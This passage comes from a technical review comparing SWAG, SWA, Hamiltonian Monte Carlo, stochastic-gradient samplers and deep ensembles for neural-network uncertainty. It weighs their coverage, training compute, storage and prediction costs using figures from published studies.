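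In principle, a user could correct the spread by tuning these settings on held-out data, but holding out a fifth of a 30-example dataset provides only six points for tuning. If a method's true coverage is 90%, an estimate from six points has a standard error of 12 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a good setting from a rather poor one. The random choice of training set adds to the uncertainty. With 50 synthetic examples, SWAG's coverage had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between training sets.

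Staber and Da Veiga suggest estimating coverage with the bootstrap, which means retraining on many resampled versions of the training set. SWAG would then lose much of its saving in computation, and on a small network the same amount of computation might be enough to run HMC.

If the goal is only to get intervals with the right coverage, conformal prediction is a simpler way to use the held-out data. It sets the width of the intervals from the errors on those points and needs no distribution over the weights. With 30 synthetic examples in *Unstable Rankings*, it reached 91.9% coverage with intervals of width 2.21, little more than a quarter of the width of SWAG's. Its guarantee holds only when the test data resemble the training data. On Concrete with 500 examples, its coverage fell to 59.2%, which suggests that the test set differed from the training data and that this difference partly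 explains SWAG's 50.8% coverage on the same data.

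## Measured costs of training, storage and prediction

The evidence so far suggests that SWAG's uncertainty usually matches the posterior less well than that of a long HMC run, so the case for SWAG depends on how much computation it saves. For an image classifier, HMC training takes so much more computation than SWAG that few people could run it at all. For a network with a few thousand weights and a hundred data points, HMC may take only minutes. SWAG can also need more storage, and more computation for prediction, than an ordinary ensemble.

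### Training an image classifier

Each leapfrog step of HMC computes a gradient on the whole training set, which takes about as much arithmetic as one epoch of ordinary training. Epochs can therefore serve as a unit for both methods. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains of 290 iterations, with 70,248 leapfrog steps in each iteration:

$$3\times 290\times 70{,}248\approx 61\text{ million epochs}$$

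Maddox and colleagues trained with SWAG for 300 epochs, or passes over the training data. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run took about 200,000 times as many, but the two teams used different networks, so the ratio doesn't measure the difference in processor time. Maddox and colleagues also trained their ordinary networks for 300 epochs. SWAG only changed the learning rate for the last part of the run and updated its averages once per epoch, so it added almost no computation to training.

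One HMC iteration took roughly an hour on 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning. A chain of 290 iterations took about 12 days, and up to three chains could run at once. At the same speed, 300 epochs of ordinary training would take 15 seconds, but ordinary training can't spread its small batches over so many processors. For the IMDB text classifier, an HMC iteration took 105 seconds, and a chain of 450 took about 13 hours.

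HMC could have used fewer steps. For a fixed path length, larger steps mean fewer gradients, and Izmailov and colleagues tried four step sizes in runs of 50 iterations:

| Step size | Leapfrog steps per iteration | Average acceptance probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 70,248 | 72.2% | 0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 14,050 | 46.3% | 0.341 |
| 0.0001 | 7,025 | 22.2% | 0.341 |
| 0.0005 | 1,405 | 12.5% | 0.895 |

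HMC runs that used a tenth of the computation had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) only 0.01 higher than the full run. However, they took larger steps and accepted every proposal, so nothing corrected the energy errors, and the samples are not guaranteed to follow the posterior. Much of the full run's computation therefore went into producing samples that could serve as a reference, which was its purpose. Izmailov and colleagues do not propose HMC as a practical method.

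In a comparison of priors, much shorter chains, with 40 samples after burn-in, beat an ordinary network at every prior width tried. Combining such a chain with the tenfold larger steps would still take about 630,000 epochs, the equivalent of 2,100 SWAG runs.

Stochastic-gradient samplers fall between the two in computation. In the same study, each of their chains took 10,000 epochs, about a six-thousandth of the HMC computation. Cyclical SGHMC still came closer to HMC's predictions than the deep ensemble of 50 networks, which took 25,000 epochs. Someone who has enough compute for a few dozen training runs and wants predictions close to the posterior's would therefore do better with cyclical SGHMC than with the ensemble. MultiSWAG with ten runs of 300 epochs each would take 3,000 epochs.

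### Storing weights and making predictions

SWAG's two running averages and $K$ deviations make $K+2$ vectors as long as the weight vector. With the usual $K=20$ that is 22 copies of the network. The HMC run on CIFAR-10 kept 720. At four bytes per number, the storage is:

| Weights in the network | One network | SWAG, $K=20$ | 720 HMC samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12 kB | 264 kB | 8.6 MB |
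| 1 million | 4 MB | 88 MB | 2.9 GB |
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 88 GB | 2.9 TB |

Storage hardly matters for the first two sizes but is a substantial concern for a model with a billion weights, even with SWAG. However, Maddox and colleagues point out that the extra vectors can stay in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor (GPU).

The SWAG runs of Toure and Stephens confirm the count to within one copy. Their text classifier had 9.9 million weights, and its SWAG distribution stored 208.4 million numbers, or about 21 copies of the weights. One copy is probably missing because the run collected only 20 iterates, and the first iterate has no earlier mean to deviate from.

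Every sampled network needs its own forward pass to make a prediction. Maddox and colleagues used 30 draws from SWAG, so a prediction takes 30 passes, compared with 720 for the full set of HMC samples. But the user chooses both numbers. Toure and Stephens drew between 200 and 512 networks from their SWAG distributions, and an HMC user can predict with a subset of the samples, which loses little when neighbouring samples resemble each other.

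Networks with batch normalisation need extra computation, because the normalisation statistics have to be recomputed from the training data for each SWAG draw. A forward pass takes about a third of the arithmetic of a training step, so 30 draws, each with one pass through the full training set, take about as much computation as ten more epochs. A user can avoid repeating this work by storing all 30 networks.

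SWAG compares less well with a small deep ensemble. An ensemble of five networks costs five times as much to train, but only five passes per prediction. On CIFAR, training four extra networks for 300 epochs means processing 60 million images, which takes about as much arithmetic as 180 million forward passes. SWAG with 30 draws needs 25 more passes per prediction than the ensemble. After about seven million predictions, SWAG has used up its saving:

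$$\frac{4\times300\times50{,}000\times3}{30-5}=7.2\text{ million}$$

A research team scoring a test set of 10,000 images will never make that many predictions, but a busy commercial service could within days. Maddox and colleagues therefore recommend SWAG when training time is limited but prediction time is not. Their example is medical imaging, where the images are large and results aren't needed instantly. SWA alone stores one network and needs one pass per prediction.

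### How long SWAG takes in practice

SWAG compares best in the times measured by Li and colleagues, who predicted the paths of particles in a fluid. Training one network took about 3.5 minutes on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, and training an ensemble of 50 took about three hours. Starting from a trained network, SWAG needed 1,000 more steps of SGD, which took 15 seconds on one card. SWAG therefore produced 50 networks in under four minutes, about 48 times faster than the ensemble.

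Drawing 50 networks took 32 milliseconds with $K=10$ and 700 milliseconds with $K=1{,}000$. Li and colleagues recommend starting with $K=100$, at which the distribution needs as much storage as about 102 copies of the network. That is twice the storage of the 50-network ensemble it replaces.

The short collection phase also makes tuning quick. Trying a new setting takes 15 seconds, whereas changing a setting of the ensemble takes another three hours. This speed mattered to Li and colleagues because they found that SWAG required careful tuning. When a run had too few steps, the sampled networks showed no uncertainty. They advise lowering the learning rate if the uncertainty looks too high everywhere, which leaves the width of the distribution to the user's judgement. On their synthetic data, they judged the ensemble's uncertainty more faithful than SWAG's. SWAG's uncertainty was lower than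 the ensemble's in the region where they had made the flow hardest to predict.

Toure and Stephens measured a much smaller saving. Their transformer took 7.7 minutes to train as an ordinary network and 64.7 minutes as an ensemble of five. SWAG took 26.6 minutes, about 3.5 times as long as one network, partly because they trained the network for 20 epochs and then added 20 more to collect iterates. Maddox and colleagues collected theirs within the normal length of training. Making predictions with 200 draws may account for some of the remaining time. The times are only roughly comparable, since five networks should not take more than eight times as long as one, and Toure and Stephens left SWAG out of the benchmark that timed other methods under matched conditions. SWAG took 105 seconds for their intensive-care model, which has 22,400 weights.

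SWAG takes little more compute than one training run if the collection phase replaces the end of training or if a short collection phase is enough. If the collection phase is as long as training, SWAG takes at least twice as much compute as training one network.

### A few thousand weights and a hundred data points

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still takes many times more computation than stochastic weight averaging on a small problem, but the difference in running time is smaller. Izmailov and colleagues sampled small regression networks with a prior variance of 0.1 and a step size of 0.00001. Their rule for the path length gives 49,673 leapfrog steps per iteration, so a chain of 100 iterations takes about five million gradient evaluations.

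For a network with 3,000 weights and 100 training points, a gradient takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and data point, or 1.8 million in all. An HMC run with five million gradients therefore takes about $9\times10^{12}$ operations, which a single processor core performing ten billion operations per second would finish in 15 minutes. By the same arithmetic, 300 epochs of SWAG take a twentieth of a second, although in practice software overhead would stretch this to seconds. HMC needs more than 16,000 times as many operations as SWAG, but for a network this small the difference is only about 15 minutes.

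This estimate could be too low, because software overhead can take up most of the time in such small gradient computations. It could also be too high, because 49,673 steps per iteration is a lot for a small network and the No-U-Turn Sampler may need far fewer. Three or four chains can run on separate cores in the same time as one.

If collecting the hundred data points took weeks, 15 minutes of computation to sample the posterior itself with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo adds little time. SWAG also fails outright on some training sets of this size, so some of the time it saves would be spent repeating runs and checking them.

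The saving also matters when someone has to repeat the fit many times. To measure marginal coverage, Staber and Da Veiga used 500 training sets for each of their problems. At 15 minutes per fit, 500 HMC runs on one core would take more than five days. HMC would also be slow for choosing experiments one at a time, which requires a new fit after every measurement.

### Sampling only some of the layers

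Allec and Ziatdinov (2025), in *Active and Transfer Learning with Partially Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied this kind of repeated fitting. In active learning, researchers use a model to choose the next experiment, usually the one with the most uncertain predicted outcome, and then refit the model with the new result. Allec and Ziatdinov simulated this with two datasets of molecules and two of materials. They started with about 20 to 60 data points, added 200 more one at a time, and repeated the process with five random seeds. They therefore had to fit about 1,000 networks per dataset for each method.

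One of the methods applied the No-U-Turn Sampler to every weight. The study ran it about 1,000 times per dataset, which suggests that a single fit at this size takes minutes rather than days. The study reports the methods' relative computing requirements but not their run times in seconds.

Their cheaper alternative samples some layers and fixes the others, and SWA supplies the fixed ones. It works as follows:

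1. Train an ordinary network and average its weights with SWA at the end.
2. Choose the layers to sample, and freeze all the others at their SWA values.
3. Give each weight in the chosen layers a normal prior centred on its SWA value.
4. Run the No-U-Turn Sampler on the chosen layers and on the noise level.

The networks had four hidden layers and an output layer. Sampling the first hidden layer and the output layer worked best. On the molecules, this nearly matched the accuracy of the fully sampled network, and its coverage approached the 95% target about as steadily. This cut computation time by nearly a factor of four. When the sampled hidden layer came later in the network, the negative log-likelihood and the coverage fluctuated as the data grew. On the steel fatigue data, the trends were less clear for all versions.

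The saving is only a factor of four, even though the first and last layers would hold just 10% of the weights with nine inputs and 32 units per hidden layer. The gradient for the first layer still has to pass back through every frozen layer above it, so freezing those layers removes at most about a third of the arithmetic per step. Most of the saving probably comes from the sampler needing fewer steps in a smaller space. Sampling only the last layers would take much less computation, because the outputs of the frozen layers below them never change and could be calculated once for the whole run. However, those versions gave less reliable uncertainty estimates.

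The method also samples a different posterior from full HMC, because the frozen layers contribute no uncertainty and the prior in the third step already depends on the data. SWA trained on the same points that later enter the likelihood. In the one-parameter model, with four measurements, noise variance 4 and prior variance 1, the posterior mean is half of $\bar y$ when the prior is centred on zero. Centring the prior on $\bar y$ moves the posterior mean to $\bar y$ and leaves the variance at 0.5. The estimate then loses the pull towards zero that usually protects against overfitting on a small dataset.

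This objection doesn't apply to a second set of experiments, in which Allec and Ziatdinov trained the first network on computer simulations and sampled with real measurements. The prior therefore adds information that the measurements lack. It gave better coverage than a standard prior centred on zero if it was wide enough for the measurements to correct the simulations.

For SWA the result is encouraging, since it suggests that an averaged network can be a good starting point for a sampler.

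### Samplers that start from trained networks

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) apply this idea to whole networks and argue in *Position* that sampling has become about as fast as optimisation. They prefer to train several networks from different random starts, as for a deep ensemble, and then start a Markov chain from each trained network. They write that sampling from good starting points takes roughly as long as the training did, whereas with older methods and software it took 10 or 100 times as long.

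On this account, running one chain takes about twice as much compute as training one network, and running ten takes as much as training 20 networks. That is far more than SWAG needs, but anyone who can train a deep ensemble could do it. If the chains gave the same samples as HMC, there would be little reason to use SWAG.

Chains started from trained networks don't give the same samples as HMC. If drawing 1,000 samples takes as long as 1,000 epochs of training, each sample takes one epoch, whereas each HMC sample on CIFAR-10 took 70,248. The chains need less computation because they make short moves near their starting points, and many also use batches of data and skip the accept-or-reject step. Successive samples therefore resemble each other, and a chain probably stays close to the solution that training found. If it does, the weight a region gets depends on how often training reaches it,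 as with MultiSWAG.

Sommer and Rügamer accept most of this. They say that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of computation, and that their approach is also an approximation. They defend omitting the accept-or-reject step by arguing that it leads to very low acceptance rates in high dimensions, and that poor starting points and too few samples cause larger errors than the step size does. The HMC runs on CIFAR-10 by Izmailov and colleagues partly support them, since those runs reached an acceptance rate of 72% but only with 70,248 tiny steps per sample.

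Sommer and Rügamer cite five papers for the timing claim, but three come from their own group, so the claim has less independent support than five citations would suggest. One of the three introduces bde, a Python package for Bayesian deep ensembles that they wrote with two colleagues.

A small regression task on aerofoil noise illustrates the claim. It used networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, run on ten processor cores. A deep ensemble needed 35 networks to match the test log-likelihood of a single chain of 1,000 samples, and took longer to train. The comparison also includes mean-field variational inference and a Laplace approximation, but not SWAG.

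For larger networks, they collect results from several papers:

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Sampler | Baseline | Loss, baseline | Loss, sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | pSMILE | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | pSMILE | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | SMS-UBU | SWA | 0.56 | 0.31 |
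| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 218 million of 8 billion | SGHMC | One SGD network | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The loss is the NLL in the first three rows and the loss on English text in the last. None of these samplers is classical HMC, and none of the baselines is SWAG.

The third row, from a 2025 paper by Paulin and colleagues, is the most relevant to weight averaging. Sampling reduced NLL from 0.56 to 0.31, but the baseline was a single averaged network, not SWAG. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Maddox and colleagues, SWAG's NLL was between 0.06 and 0.33 lower than SWA's, depending on the network, so SWAG might close much of the 0.25 gap or little of it. The row shows that sampling beats having no weight uncertainty, but not that it beats SWAG.

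Sommer and Rügamer also say that Paulin and colleagues used SWA to find starting points. If so, SWA was part of the sampling method as well as the baseline it was compared with.

In the Llama row, the sampler recognised unfamiliar text much better (AUROC 0.95 against 0.80) but had a higher loss on English.

### What remains expensive about sampling

Even if training and sampling take equally long, prediction does not get faster. Ten chains of 1,000 samples give 10,000 networks, and every prediction needs a forward pass through each of them. Split across ten processor cores, these passes take as long as 1,000 passes on one core. Sommer and Rügamer likewise report that the slowest of the recent methods they compare take up to 1,000 times as long to predict as a single network, even on ten cores. These figures exclude the time to load the networks from disk.

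SWAG's 30 passes take little computation by comparison. It also needs less storage. For a network with a million weights, 10,000 samples take up 40 GB, against 88 MB for SWAG with $K=20$. Sommer and Rügamer still recommend saving nearly all the samples, because disk space is cheap, and later compressing them into a smaller set that gives similar predictions. They regard this compression as one of the main open problems. For now, the alternative is to keep only every tenth or hundredth sample, which they consider wasteful.

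Samplers that use batches are also hard to tune because they are very sensitive to the batch size, the step size and the amount of added noise. Sommer and Rügamer say that users have little evidence to guide these choices. SWAG is also sensitive to its learning rate, but a failed attempt takes less computation. Software exists for running the samplers, but there are few tools for storing, compressing and deploying thousands of networks. The usual convergence checks are also of limited help.

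Compute and storage are not a serious problem for a small network that makes few predictions, and running ten chains from trained networks is practical. If a large network must return predictions quickly, averaging over samples from the chains may take too long, and SWAG with 30 draws may also be too slow. SWA with temperature scaling needs only one forward pass per prediction, but it can't identify inputs for which the network had little training data.

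The table lists the computing resources used for training, storage and prediction. A dash means that the amount depends on settings that differ between runs or that no figure is available.

| Method and task | Training cost | Copies of the weights stored | Forward passes per prediction | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network, CIFAR-10 | 500 epochs | 1 | 1 | 8 TPUs |
| SWA, CIFAR-10 | 300 epochs | 1 | 1 | GPU |
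| SWAG, CIFAR-10 | 300 epochs | 22 | 30 | GPU |
| SGLD, one chain, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 epochs | 900 | 900 | 8 TPUs |
| Deep ensemble of 50, CIFAR-10 | 25,000 epochs | 50 | 50 | 8 TPUs |
| HMC, three chains, CIFAR-10 | 61 million epochs | 720 | 720 | 512 TPUs |
| HMC, three chains, IMDB | 34 million epochs | 1,200 | 1,200 | 512 TPUs |
| SWAG, particle paths | 3.5 minutes plus 15 seconds | 102 | 50 | Two RTX 3090 cards, then one |
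| Deep ensemble of 50, particle paths | 3 hours | 50 | 50 | Two RTX 3090 cards |
| SWAG, text transformer | 27 minutes | 21 | 200 | GPU |
| Deep ensemble of 5, text transformer | 65 minutes | 5 | 5 | GPU |
| Ten chains of 1,000 samples from trained networks | About twice the time to train ten networks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 processor cores |
| No-U-Turn Sampler on two of five layers | About a quarter of the time for all layers | – | – | – |
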